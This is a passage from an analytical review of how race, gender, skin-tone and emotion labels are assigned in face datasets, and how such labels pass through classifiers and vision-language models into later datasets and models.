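Differences between countries are hard to interpret without knowing how much people in the same country disagree. Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Chehre*. They asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis on video, then transferred the movements to computer-generated faces to protect the performers' privacy. A separate group of 1,242 people rated the resulting 2,111 clips, with about 30 raters per clip. The raters were all recruited from one North American university and were 20 years old on average.

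Although the raters were so alike, Krippendorff's alpha for the label they thought fitted best was only 0.305. Some of this disagreement comes from labels with similar meanings. The choices for one emoji were "Angry", "Annoyed", "Frustrated" and "Furious", so two raters could see the same face and still pick different labels. Transferring the movements may also have blurred some expressions, though the team removed clips that at least two raters called jittery.

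Azari and colleagues asked the raters for their country of birth and ancestry, but left the analysis of cultural differences to future work. *Chehre* does show that an auditor who has one annotator in Canada and one in Korea label each face should expect plenty of disagreement even if culture has no effect. To find a cultural difference, the auditor needs many annotators in each place and has to compare the gap between the groups with the spread within them.

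### Region, nationality and ethnicity as stand-ins for culture

None of these experiments measured culture directly. Schumann and colleagues call location a "proxy for cultural context and lived experience". But pay also differed across their five countries, from about $6 an hour in India to $19 in Hungary, and annotators' screens may have differed too. Someone who labels quickly on a dim monitor may choose darker tones whatever their culture. The team also didn't test whether the language of the task mattered.

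Country is also a crude way to group annotators. Annotators from Chennai and Srinagar both count as Indian, although they probably grew up among people with quite different skin tones. Data workers may also differ from most of their compatriots, since they tend to be young, live in cities and spend their days online.

Grouping annotators by ethnicity has the opposite weakness of combining people from different countries. Haliburton and colleagues put all their Black participants in one group wherever they lived, although a Black Londoner may share more assumptions about income and dress with a White Londoner than with someone in Lagos. Differences in labels between ethnic groups could therefore come from upbringing, experience of discrimination or country of residence.

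Psychologists who study infants have found a way to separate some of these factors. In *Infants are sensitive to cultural differences in emotions at 11 months*, researchers showed Australian infants the expressions of three groups of mothers: White Australians, Australians of East Asian descent, and Japanese women in Japan. The East Asian Australian mothers live in the same country as the White Australians but look more like the Japanese mothers, who live in a different culture.

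An audit could apply the same design to annotators. Korean Americans, White Americans and Koreans in Seoul could label the same faces with the same instructions, on similar screens and for comparable pay. If the Korean Americans' labels were closer to the White Americans', the likelier explanation for differences between the groups would be where people grew up, and if they were closer to those from Seoul, it would be something families pass on. Some doubt would remain, because Korean Americans often grow up with both cultures, and people who emigrate may have differed from their neighbours before they left.

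Researchers could also ask annotators directly about experience that might affect their labels, such as which faces they see every day, and test whether the answers predict the labels better than nationality does. If they do, dataset makers could recruit annotators for that experience instead of using country as a rough substitute.

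## Checking labels against an outside reference

Schumann and colleagues compared their annotators' answers with the tones Ellis Monk assigned, which are themselves one person's judgement. If people everywhere see a face as darker against a white wall, Monk and a thousand annotators will agree on the same wrong tone.

An outside reference is a measurement whose errors have different sources from the annotators' errors. For example, a colour meter that lights the skin itself gives the same reading whatever the colour of the wall. If the labels differ from such a reference for women but not for men, the auditor learns something about the annotators that relabelling could not reveal. Auditors have used codes for muscle movements, colour meter readings, and the answers of the people in the pictures. Some labels, such as "Attractive", have no outside reference because they depend only on viewers'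 opinions.

### Facial movements and the label "happy"

In 1978 Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a system that describes facial movements as numbered action units, without naming emotions. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 6 raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, and unit 4 lowers the brows.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used these units to test whether annotators judge men and women by the same standard. They call "happy" labels unbiased if

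P(happy | units 6 and 12, man) = P(happy | units 6 and 12, woman)

A man and a woman who make the same facial movements should be equally likely to be labelled as smiling. Comparing the overall rates at which men and women get the label would not test this, because the women in a dataset may really smile more than the men.

They ran OpenFace, a program that detects action units, on two sets of laboratory photographs and three sets from the web. For datasets without gender labels, they used a classifier trained on FairFace, which Joo had co-created. The table gives the percentage of faces labelled "happy".

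| Dataset | Lips and cheeks raised: men | Lips and cheeks raised: women | Only lips raised: men | Only lips raised: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8 | 77.1 | too few | too few |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1 | 87.0 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| AffectNet, labelled by people (web) | 77.8 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |

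All the gaps in the web datasets are statistically significant, and none in the laboratory datasets are. The web gap is reversed for "angry". Among AffectNet faces with lowered brows, 28.7% of the men and 11.2% of the women have the label, and in RAF-DB the figures are 29.5% and 6.1%. The anger test is less strict because Chen and Joo define anger by four action units and had too few pictures to hold all four fixed at once. They held one fixed at a time, so the men with lowered brows may also have had tighter lips than the women.

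Chen and Joo attribute the difference between the two kinds of dataset to who labelled them. Experts often vet laboratory pictures, while untrained people often label web pictures and bring their stereotypes to the task. This explanation doesn't fit AffectNet, which has one of the larger gaps even though its makers trained their twelve annotators.

The lack of a clear gap in the laboratory datasets is also weak evidence. In the Chicago Face Database, among people with only their lips raised, women are labelled "happy" 10.4 percentage points more often than men. This is almost the same gap as in ExpW, but the whole database has only 1,207 pictures, so it could be chance. The people in these photographs were also posing named expressions, so the labels mostly record what the photographer asked for and leave little room for annotators' stereotypes.

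### When the reference itself makes mistakes

Chen and Joo checked OpenFace against 24,600 pictures that experts had coded by hand. Its accuracy on raised lip corners was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women, and they concluded that it was fair enough to serve as a benchmark. But equal accuracy alone does not show that it is fair.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women, 400 of them smiling, and 1,000 men, 300 of them smiling. The annotators label every smiling face "happy" and no others. The software is right on 88% of the faces of each sex.

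- It detects a smile on 352 of the 400 smiling women and, wrongly, on 72 of the other 600. Of these 424 women, 83% have the "happy" label.
- It detects a smile on 264 of the 300 smiling men and, wrongly, on 84 of the other 700. Of these 348 men, 76% have the label.

The test would show a seven-point gap even though no annotator was biased. Among faces without a detected smile, the gap would be three points. In AffectNet, the gap was eight points among faces with raised lip corners and three points among those without.

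The women in AffectNet seem to smile more than the men. Chen and Joo's published rates imply that OpenFace detected raised lip corners on about 39% of the women and 27% of the men. In the laboratory sets, men and women posed the same expressions about equally often, so software errors would produce no gap there. Such errors could therefore explain much of the pattern that Chen and Joo attribute to annotators.

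This is probably not the full explanation. Chen and Joo cite psychological experiments in which viewers perceived women's faces as happier than men's even when the smiles were equally strong. A better estimate would require trained coders to label the action units in a few thousand of the web pictures.

The anger result has another problem. OpenFace initially judged correctly whether brows were lowered for 85.4% of the men and 92.8% of the women. Chen and Joo then chose a separate threshold for each sex, which brought the figures to 85.7% and 85.5%, mainly by making the software less accurate for women. If the new threshold for women counted relaxed brows as lowered more often, many of the women classed as scowling would not have been scowling, and annotators would have been right to call fewer of them angry. Chen and Joo don't report which way the threshold moved.

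### Race and age

Chen and Joo found no consistent racial bias in the "happy" labels. Among ExpW faces with raised lips and cheeks, 81.5% of Asian, 83.3% of Black and 81.0% of White faces had the label. Some comparisons in other datasets were statistically significant, but the order of the groups varied.

Faces that the software classified as Middle Eastern got the label least often of six groups in both ExpW (79.8%) and AffectNet (71.8%). This could reflect a stereotype or the way the software assigns race. If it tended to put bearded men in this group, the gap between the sexes would appear as a gap between races. Most of the web datasets are also overwhelmingly White, so a small bias against another group could easily have gone unnoticed.

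Chen and Joo report that younger people generally got the "happy" label more often. In RAF-DB, however, people aged 40 to 69 got it most often among faces with lips and cheeks raised.

### How neutral action units are

Action units describe movement, so an annotator who only has to decide whether a lip corner went up has less room for stereotypes than one who has to name a feeling. But people still do the coding, or train the software that does it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report in their review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, that expert coders reach a reliability of about 0.8 for single units after weeks of training. Software matches the experts on more than 90% of well-lit, frontal laboratory pictures, but in a 2017 competition with everyday pictures, its accuracy was below 83%.

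The larger difficulty is inferring an emotion from a facial movement. Chen and Joo define happiness by raised cheeks and lip corners, a definition that comes from Ekman's work. Feldman Barrett's team reviewed the evidence for such definitions and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance, but not reliably enough to infer the feeling from the face. People also scowl when they concentrate. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced the smile that Chen and Joo use as their benchmark. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time.

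Feldman Barrett and colleagues found no physical measure that identifies an emotion, so the body isn't a better reference either. For example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Researchers therefore compare faces with what the participants report feeling, what observers infer, or what the researchers expected the situation to provoke. They often call the result "accuracy", although it measures agreement.

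Other psychologists disagree about how pessimistic to be. *Mapping the Passions*, a reply in the same journal, argues that evidence about six emotions can't settle what faces reveal in general, because people distinguish dozens of emotions and also express them with the voice and body. Psychologists also disagree about how strong the link between expressions and emotions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that had coded complete expressions and found an average effect size of 0.13 for their co-occurrence with the predicted emotion. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that the association in those data is larger than most effects in social psychology. Both readings can be right, because a link that is strong by the standards of a field that studies averages can still be useless for telling whether a particular man in a photograph is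 angry.

An auditor can check whether annotators apply one standard to both sexes, as Chen and Joo did, without knowing what anyone felt. Correcting the labels is more of a problem. If a dataset's makers changed every label to match action units 6 and 12, the labels would be consistent, but they would also contain Ekman's definition of happiness. Using his definitions is even more doubtful for other emotions, since Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed gasp that he assigned to fear as a threat.

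### A colour meter and the Fitzpatrick scale

Skin colour is easier to check, because an instrument can measure it. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, used data on 345 people from a US government-funded test in Maryland, of whom 181 described themselves as Black and 164 as White. Staff measured the lightness of both of each person's cheeks using a colour meter with its own lamps. The researchers compared these readings with photographs and with each person's self-reported Fitzpatrick type.

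The photographs came from many cameras over several years, all under the same office lighting. The lightness of a person's face still varied by 38 or 39 points on average between their lightest and darkest pictures, while the average difference between Black and White participants was only 13 points. The correlation between lightness in the photographs and the meter readings was 0.45, and it rose to 0.92 when Howard and colleagues used a single camera and corrected for a grey background.

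The Fitzpatrick types did poorly too. Howard and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the types matched the readings. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.51 for Fitzpatrick type and 0.68 for self-reported race. Within each racial group, tau for Fitzpatrick type fell to 0.23. So if one Black participant chose type V and another chose type VI, that was only weak evidence of whose skin was darker.

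Race probably predicted skin lightness so well because the sample contained only two groups, with very different average skin tones. In a sample that included Indians, Mexicans and Filipinos, race would be a much worse guide to lightness. The weak result within groups is more useful to auditors because it doesn't depend on this contrast.

Howard and colleagues also showed that a bad measure of skin tone can mislead an error audit. They simulated scores from a face recognition system that depended on lightness, age and gender, but not on race. They then ran a statistical procedure on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to choose which factors mattered. With the meter's readings, the procedure included lightness 97.2% of the time and wrongly included race 16.5% of the time. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it included lightness only 29.2% of the time and race 99.6% of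 the time. An auditor relying on the photographs would have concluded that the system discriminated by race, when its scores depended on skin lightness.

The study concludes that nobody should use Fitzpatrick types to evaluate computer vision, and that types assigned from photographs, as in Gender Shades, aren't Fitzpatrick types. The second point is correct by the scale's medical definition, which concerns sunburn. But the study doesn't show how wrong the labels in Gender Shades are, because nobody in it judged skin tone by eye. People partly correct for bad light when they look at a face, which averaging pixels doesn't do.

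Meter readings also have limits. Staff in Maryland didn't clean the participants' skin first, so the readings include makeup, and a reading taken in May may not match a photograph from another season. The method works only for new datasets whose makers meet the people they photograph, so it can't be used on the celebrities in CelebA.

### Asking the people pictured

Dataset makers who recruit their participants can ask them for labels. Meta did this for Casual Conversations v2, which contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants talking to a camera in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Participants gave their own age, gender, language, location and disabilities, and described their physical features and adornments. Trained annotators labelled apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. The labels also cover what people are doing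 in the videos, according to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), which used the dataset to test AI models.

Sony went further with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it presented in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), participants reported their age, pronouns, nationality and ancestry, and described their skin, hair and eyes, choosing skin tones from colour palettes.

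For skin, hair and eye colour, Sony asked for both the natural colour and the apparent colour in the picture. Someone with dyed hair or a tan can therefore have two different labels that are both correct. Quality checkers at the companies Sony hired could change the apparent colour but not the natural one.

FHIBE has labels for ancestry instead of race or ethnicity, which Hutiri and Hoag call socially constructed concepts. Participants choose their ancestry from world regions such as Africa or Asia and their subregions. The dataset also has no labels for emotions and no evaluative labels such as "Attractive". Sony collected height, weight, disability, pregnancy, country of residence and family relationships between participants, but releases these only as totals to protect participants.

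Self-report also makes checking harder. For the apparent features, Sony sent 70 pictures to every company it had hired, had each company label them three times, and compared the results. Hutiri and Hoag write that no such test was possible for age, pronouns, ancestry or natural skin tone, and Sony looked only for systematic errors in those answers. A second person can't know a participant's ancestry better than the participant does. But Sony could have asked some participants the same questions again a few months later, which would at least have shown how stable their answers were.

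How much to trust a self-report depends on the label. A person's pronouns are whatever they say they are. People also know their own age, though some will lie about it. Self-reports of natural skin tone can be checked, because a meter can measure it. Howard and colleagues asked people about sunburn rather than colour, so their study doesn't show that FHIBE's palettes fail, but it is a reason to check the palettes against a meter.

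### When a perceived label is the right one

Self-report measures the wrong thing for some questions, although it is often described as the better kind of label. Employers, police officers and landlords who discriminate usually act on how they perceive people, without asking how those people identify. If a stranger attacks a Sikh man because he thinks the man is Muslim, an auditor who has only the man's self-reported label, "Sikh", can't explain the attack.

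Feldman Barrett and colleagues cite research in which defendants whom people perceived as untrustworthy received harsher sentences, and people are more likely to form that impression of someone whose face naturally resembles a scowl. The label "angry" would be false as a description of how such a defendant feels, but it could still be an accurate and useful record of what jurors see.

Hanna and colleagues advise matching the measure of race to the question, and the same applies to gender. An auditor needs perceived gender to test whether a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants who look like women. Testing whether a service works equally well for women and men, including trans women and men, requires self-reported gender, because a stranger's guess may put people in the wrong group.

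Perceived labels have to come from the people whose perceptions are being studied, a point that defenders of such labels sometimes overlook. If the question is how police in Texas see people, labels from office workers in Manila are a poor substitute, however closely the workers agree with one another. In such an audit, the annotators' cultural assumptions are what the auditor wants to measure rather than an error.

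A dataset could include both self-reported and perceived labels, and the only obstacle is cost. Results for people whose two labels differ would be especially informative, because they would show whether software responds to appearance or to something else that varies with identity.

### Self-report across countries

Asking the people pictured to label themselves avoids relying on an annotator's guess, but someone still has to decide which answers they can choose from. A Brazilian who calls himself *pardo*, a census category for people of mixed ancestry, would find no equivalent on an American form and would have to pick "Black", "White" or "Other". His choice would be recorded as self-reported, even though he would not have used that word.

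Sony avoids this problem by asking about geography, but its regions create others. An African American could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both. When Sony checked the diversity of its annotators, it split anyone who named a region without a subregion equally among that region's subregions, so a Canadian who ticked only "Americas" counted as one-quarter Caribbean.

Pronoun labels work even less well across cultures. Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian use one word for both "he" and "she", so a question about pronouns relies on a distinction that those languages don't make. Hutiri and Hoag also warn that in some jurisdictions a person's pronouns are sensitive and could lead to discrimination. Sony let participants answer "Prefer not to say", which protects them. But people with the most reason to fear disclosing their pronouns will probably choose that answer most often, so the dataset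 may make it look as if some countries have hardly any trans people.

### The cost in size

Consent and self-report limit how many people a dataset can include. FHIBE has about a twentieth as many pictures as CelebA and a fifth as many people. If its 1,981 people were spread evenly over two sexes, five regions of ancestry and three age bands, each combination would contain about 66. An auditor who measured a 5% error rate in one such group would have a margin of error of about five points, and couldn't distinguish that rate from zero or 10%. Real groups are uneven, so some would be much smaller.

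The participants also differ from the public. Sony excluded children because it is difficult to make sure their consent is informed, so FHIBE can't be used to test whether software fails on them. Sony also excluded residents and nationals of countries under US sanctions, including Iran.

Several thousand people are enough to find large errors in existing software, but far too few to train a new face recognition system. Sony's terms also forbid using FHIBE for training, except to detect or reduce bias. Developers who need millions of faces still have to get them elsewhere, usually from the web, with labels assigned by strangers or other programs.

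## How labels pass into models and later datasets

A classifier trained on CelebA's "Attractive" labels will, by design, call much the same faces attractive. The assumptions in labels could also influence general-purpose models whose makers never wanted a judgement about anyone's face, though the evidence for this is statistical and open to dispute. Their spread into new datasets is easy to document, because dataset makers describe in their own papers how they used programs trained on old labels to assign new ones.

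### Labelling two hundred million people by machine

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images, each paired with a caption from its website. Researchers use it to train vision-language models, programs that connect pictures with words. It came without labels for gender or race. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added these labels in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* to find out how the collection portrays different groups.

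A detection program found the people in the images. The team discarded detections less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199,931,986 people, far too many for human annotators. So the team had three vision-language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) label a sample, trained a faster classifier on pictures where the models agreed, and used it to label everyone.

For gender, each model sorted three million pictures into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of both genders) or "unclear". All three gave the same answer for about 73% of them, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.735. They agreed on "female" 739,915 times and on "male" 703,756 times, but on "mixed" only 18,997 times. LLaVA hardly ever chose "mixed", so the team added a fourth model for that label.

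The trained classifier matched the agreed labels on 97.2% of the test pictures, but this overstates its accuracy because every model had agreed on most of those pictures. It also matched human labels for 95% of the people in the Phase dataset, but for only 90% in Meta's FACET. Girrbach and colleagues found that several other programs all differed from FACET's annotators on 10% to 13% of the people, and concluded that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are probably noise. Some of the disputed labels do look wrong, but other disputed pictures show people who are partly hidden, and programs that learnt from similar web pictures can easily make the same mistake.

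For race, the team used seven categories from FairFace and similar datasets. For each category they took a million pictures whose captions contained a matching country or term, such as "Korea" or "Latina". They kept a picture only if all three models assigned it to the category its caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" and 2.7% for "Latino".

The 2.7% reflects the captions and the country list as well as the models' uncertainty. A picture with "Mexico" in its caption may show an American tourist. Girrbach and colleagues' country list also put Haiti and Jamaica under "Latino", so a Jamaican sprinter would count only if all three models called him Latino. The list moved Sudan from "Middle Eastern" to "Black" and left out Central Asia and the Pacific islands. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective.

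Three programs all classified the people in the remaining 26,809 pictures as Latino, and the team used 25,000 of these pictures to train and test the classifier. It recognised 91% of the Latinos in its test set, compared with 84% of the Southeast Asians, but the filter had already removed most of the Latinos it could have misclassified.

Two people labelled 648 of the pictures. For race, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier and the people also confused the same groups, mainly White with Latino and Middle Eastern, and East Asian with Southeast Asian. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is largely subjective, which seems right. The similar kappas mean that the classifier can stand in for a second annotator of the same kind.

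### From captions to models

The team then compared these labels with the captions. In pictures whose captions contain one of 63 crime words, such as "thief" or "arrest", the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was three times their share in the whole dataset. The share was 51% higher than usual for people labelled Black and 22% lower for people labelled White or East Asian.

The classifier may have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. It learnt that category from pictures, many of them probably news photographs, whose captions name countries such as Iraq and Syria. The pictures showed people's clothes as well as their faces, and if the classifier associated uniforms with the label, it would overcount Middle Eastern people in pictures of violence. That probably doesn't explain a threefold difference, but human labels on the crime pictures would have shown how much of the difference is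 real.

To test whether such associations reach the models, the researchers looked at gender. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated for each word how often its captions came with pictures of women rather than men. They then measured the gender bias of CLIP models, which score how well a word fits a picture:

bias of a word = (average score with pictures of women − average score with pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the scores

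A straight line fitted to the results had an R² between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures of women and men Girrbach and colleagues used for the scores. They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion make pictures for each word and counted the women in them, which gave R² values of 0.64 and 0.63. They conclude that the data predict 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias.

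That summary is easy to misread because R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, ignores any bias that affects all words equally. Suppose 80% of the captioned pictures of nurses, 50% of those of clerks and 20% of those of pilots show women, while the figures for a generator's pictures are 60%, 30% and 0%. The line fits perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator's pictures of every job are 20 points more male than the data. Stable Diffusion showed a similar bias, generating mostly men for many words whose captioned pictures showed mostly women.

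The data probably cause some of the bias. The CLIP models in the test learnt to associate words with faces from LAION-400M, so an association that matches its captions probably came from them. But the correlation doesn't show which feature of the captions matters. A model could associate "nurse" with women because the nurses in the pictures are women, or because "nurse" often appears near other words associated with women. The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion, because its makers trained it on a different LAION collection and took its text encoder from an OpenAI model.

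The measurements also both depend on InternVL3, which helped label the pictures used to train the gender classifier and classified the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures as women or men. If it tends to label anyone in an apron as a woman, the correlation will rise even if the data had no effect on the generator.

To support a causal claim, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on data with, for example, equal numbers of male and female sailors. Girrbach and colleagues recommend such rebalancing for race, where their results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who weren't white. Even from a successful experiment, we would learn about the captions, which website owners wrote, because the models never saw the race and gender labels that the team added afterwards.

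### Categories that travel with a classifier

Dataset makers who need race or gender labels often take them from an existing classifier, which costs almost nothing. A classifier can only assign the categories it was trained on, so those categories carry over to the new dataset, along with the habits of whoever labelled its training data.

RFW, one of the four datasets that Khan and Fu compared, is an early example. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) assigned race labels to Asians and Indians from the nationality recorded in Freebase, and to Caucasians and Africans using Face++, one of the commercial services that Gender Shades had tested. They accepted a person only if Face++ assigned the same race to most of that person's pictures, and they checked some of the low-confidence pictures by hand. Mistakes that Face++ made with high confidence therefore had a good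 chance of remaining in the dataset.

In RFW, the label "Asian" is based on nationality, while "African" is based on appearance. An African American singer would count as African, but a Chinese American singer would normally not count as Asian. For Black and White faces, Khan and Fu's RFW classifier mostly reproduced Face++'s labels rather than human annotators' judgments.

Wang and colleagues also tested Face++ on RFW, along with services from Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. Face++ was the most accurate at matching faces in every racial group, but there is no clear sign that it gained an advantage from having helped to select the Caucasian and African faces. Its lead over the runner-up was about 3.5 points for Caucasians and 1.2 for Africans, compared with about 2.2 for Asians and 1.4 for Indians, whom it had not helped to select.

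More recent teams have used the FairFace classifier in the same way. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested whether software that estimates where someone is looking is equally accurate for everyone. The two standard datasets had no gender or ethnicity labels, so the team used the FairFace model to label each person. A human annotator then corrected apparent mistakes and wrote "Unsure" when in doubt.

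The published ethnicities are "Caucasian", "Asian" and "Afro-American". Every video frame has one of these labels or "Unsure", so frames of a Mexican or Iranian participant must also be labelled this way. The analysis leaves out the "Unsure" frames, which make up 1% of one dataset and 8% of the other. The human check is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who sees the program's answer first and changes only apparent mistakes will tend to accept any plausible answer, even one they wouldn't have chosen on a blank form.

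Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Universality*, went further and treated apparent ethnicity as culture. Their dataset, GCC-FER, has 23,934 short video clips of facial expressions by four "cultural groups": African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. Two annotators assigned each clip to a group by looking at it, and agreed on 89.4% of the clips, with a kappa of 0.786. The prediction from DeepFace, the program that did so badly at identifying the gender of generated Black women, counted as a third vote when its confidence was at least 75%. The team kept a clip if two of the three votes matched, so DeepFace made a difference only for the roughly one clip in ten on which the annotators disagreed.

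The larger problem is that the votes were about looks, so an actor from Paris and a farmer from Kenya can both count as culturally African. Singh and colleagues trained another classifier to predict the groups and took its 88% accuracy as confirmation that the "cultural grouping" is consistent, but this shows only that the groups look different on video. Some of the accuracy could come from the source of the clips, because the African and South Asian clips are from YouTube and the others are film scenes from DFEW.

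Singh and colleagues also measured the average muscle movements in each group and designed an expression recogniser that uses these averages to adjust its reading of a face. Film actors and people on YouTube probably move their faces differently whatever their culture, so the "African" average may partly reflect the use of YouTube videos. The team also calculated a single average across all groups for when a person's group is unknown.

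General-purpose models now also assign racial labels to images. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort generated pictures into White, Black, Asian and Hispanic/Latino. These American categories suited the study because it compared the results with US census data.

### Labelling by hand in WIDER-FAIR

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided programs when adding demographic labels to WIDER FACE, a benchmark for software that finds faces in pictures. An earlier team had hired human annotators to do this but used a model based on FairFace to decide when it had enough faces from a group. Moussi and colleagues objected that the model's biases could affect the selection. They had one person label the perceived sex and ethnicity of every face in 16,256 of the images, and they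 warn users that one person's labels may contain unintended bias.

An annotator assigned the labels by hand, but the four ethnicities (Asian, Black, Indian and White) are almost the same as in RFW. The annotator could also choose "Undetermined", or "Other" for people such as Native Americans, but the team deleted any picture containing a face with either label. They did this to avoid forcing an uncertain label on anyone, which is sensible for portraits but can remove many group pictures. If the annotator were unsure about 5% of faces, 95% of portraits would remain, but only about 60% of pictures of ten people (0.95^10).

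The published examples include two pictures of Barack Obama, and his skin looks much lighter in one than in the other. Moussi and colleagues see this as a reason to label ethnicity instead of skin tone. But the pictures don't establish his ethnicity either. Obama's mother was white, and an annotator in Brazil who didn't recognise him might have wanted a category for mixed ancestry.

To check the labels, the team followed a procedure from FairFace. A face recognition program turned each clear picture into 128 numbers, and the team tested whether faces with similar numbers had the same label. Most did, so the team concluded that the labels are coherent. The test supports that conclusion but does not show whether the labels are correct, since an annotator who put every Turk under "White" would pass about as easily as one who put every Turk under "Asian".

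### When a person agrees with a program

Several of these teams present agreement between people and programs as a sign that the labels are good. But a person and a program can make the same mistakes, just as two annotators can.

Suppose 1,000 people have reported their own race, and 150 of them are Latinos whom an annotator and a program would both call White, because both learnt from pictures in which Latinos have darker skin. Each also makes mistakes on 5% of the faces, unrelated to the other's mistakes. The two would agree on about 90% of the faces, although each would be wrong about 19% of them. If they were wrong equally often but all their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only about two-thirds. An auditor therefore can't tell from 90% agreement alone whether the two rarely make mistakes or often make the same ones.

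In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026), several vision-language models agreed fairly well about whether a picture reveals someone's gender, with a kappa of 0.68. But where they differed from the human labels, they were right only 18% of the time. Among other things, they had found gender in statues, dolls and drawings. This is a reason to be cautious about the inference Girrbach and colleagues made about FACET, though the tasks differed.

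Different models can also favour the same categories. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an earlier version of one of the models that labelled LAION-400M, classified 73% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. LaViDa-Dream did so for 84%, and also classified 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. A dataset maker who used these two models to check each other would find that both gave most Southeast Asian faces the label East Asian.

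### Whose judgements the models reproduce

If vision-language models are going to label future datasets, it matters whether they label faces as people in one region would. The most thorough recent test, in *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), used artworks instead of faces. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic, most of them living in Britain, China and Egypt respectively, chose the emotion that each of 6,792 artworks evoked in them. The three groups had the same majority answer for only 13.6% of the works.

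Chen and colleagues then asked 16 models to predict each group's answer. Every model did best on the English speakers, and all but one did worst on the Arabic speakers. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, was right 59% of the time for English, 51% for Chinese and 40% for Arabic. Agreement within each group was about equal, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.31 and 0.32, so noisier Arabic labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

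When the team trained open models on the labels of all three groups, the gaps changed. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 44% to 76% for Chinese and from 55% to 68% for English. Chinese viewers had therefore already been predictable, but the model had not learnt how they see things. This is closer to causal evidence than the LAION correlations, because the researchers gave a model new labels and its answers changed.

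Other results suggest smaller regional differences. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) compared a model's ratings of artworks with those of people from 42 countries. The model seemed to favour Tunisian taste over Turkish taste by 0.50 points, but Tunisia and Turkey each had only one rater. Among the seven nationalities with at least 20 raters, the model's bias varied by only 0.06.

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues compared attractiveness ratings of 102 face photographs by 2,513 people and four commercial models. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice. The models gave higher scores than the people but ranked the faces in much the same order. All but Grok also agreed closely with one another. The models probably learnt from many of the same captions, so their agreement need not reflect an objective standard of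 beauty. The team compared the models with raters of different sexes, ages and sexual preferences, but couldn't test whether the models were closer to raters of one ethnicity.

A direct test would have models and people in several regions rate the same faces under the same instructions. *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) used this design for 13 traits on 120 faces from the Chicago Face Database, though newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The same method would work for dataset labels such as "Attractive" or "Latino". The test should also vary the prompt, because Azari and colleagues found that a model prompted to be "unfriendly and dominant" rated the same facial expression as more desperate and annoyed.
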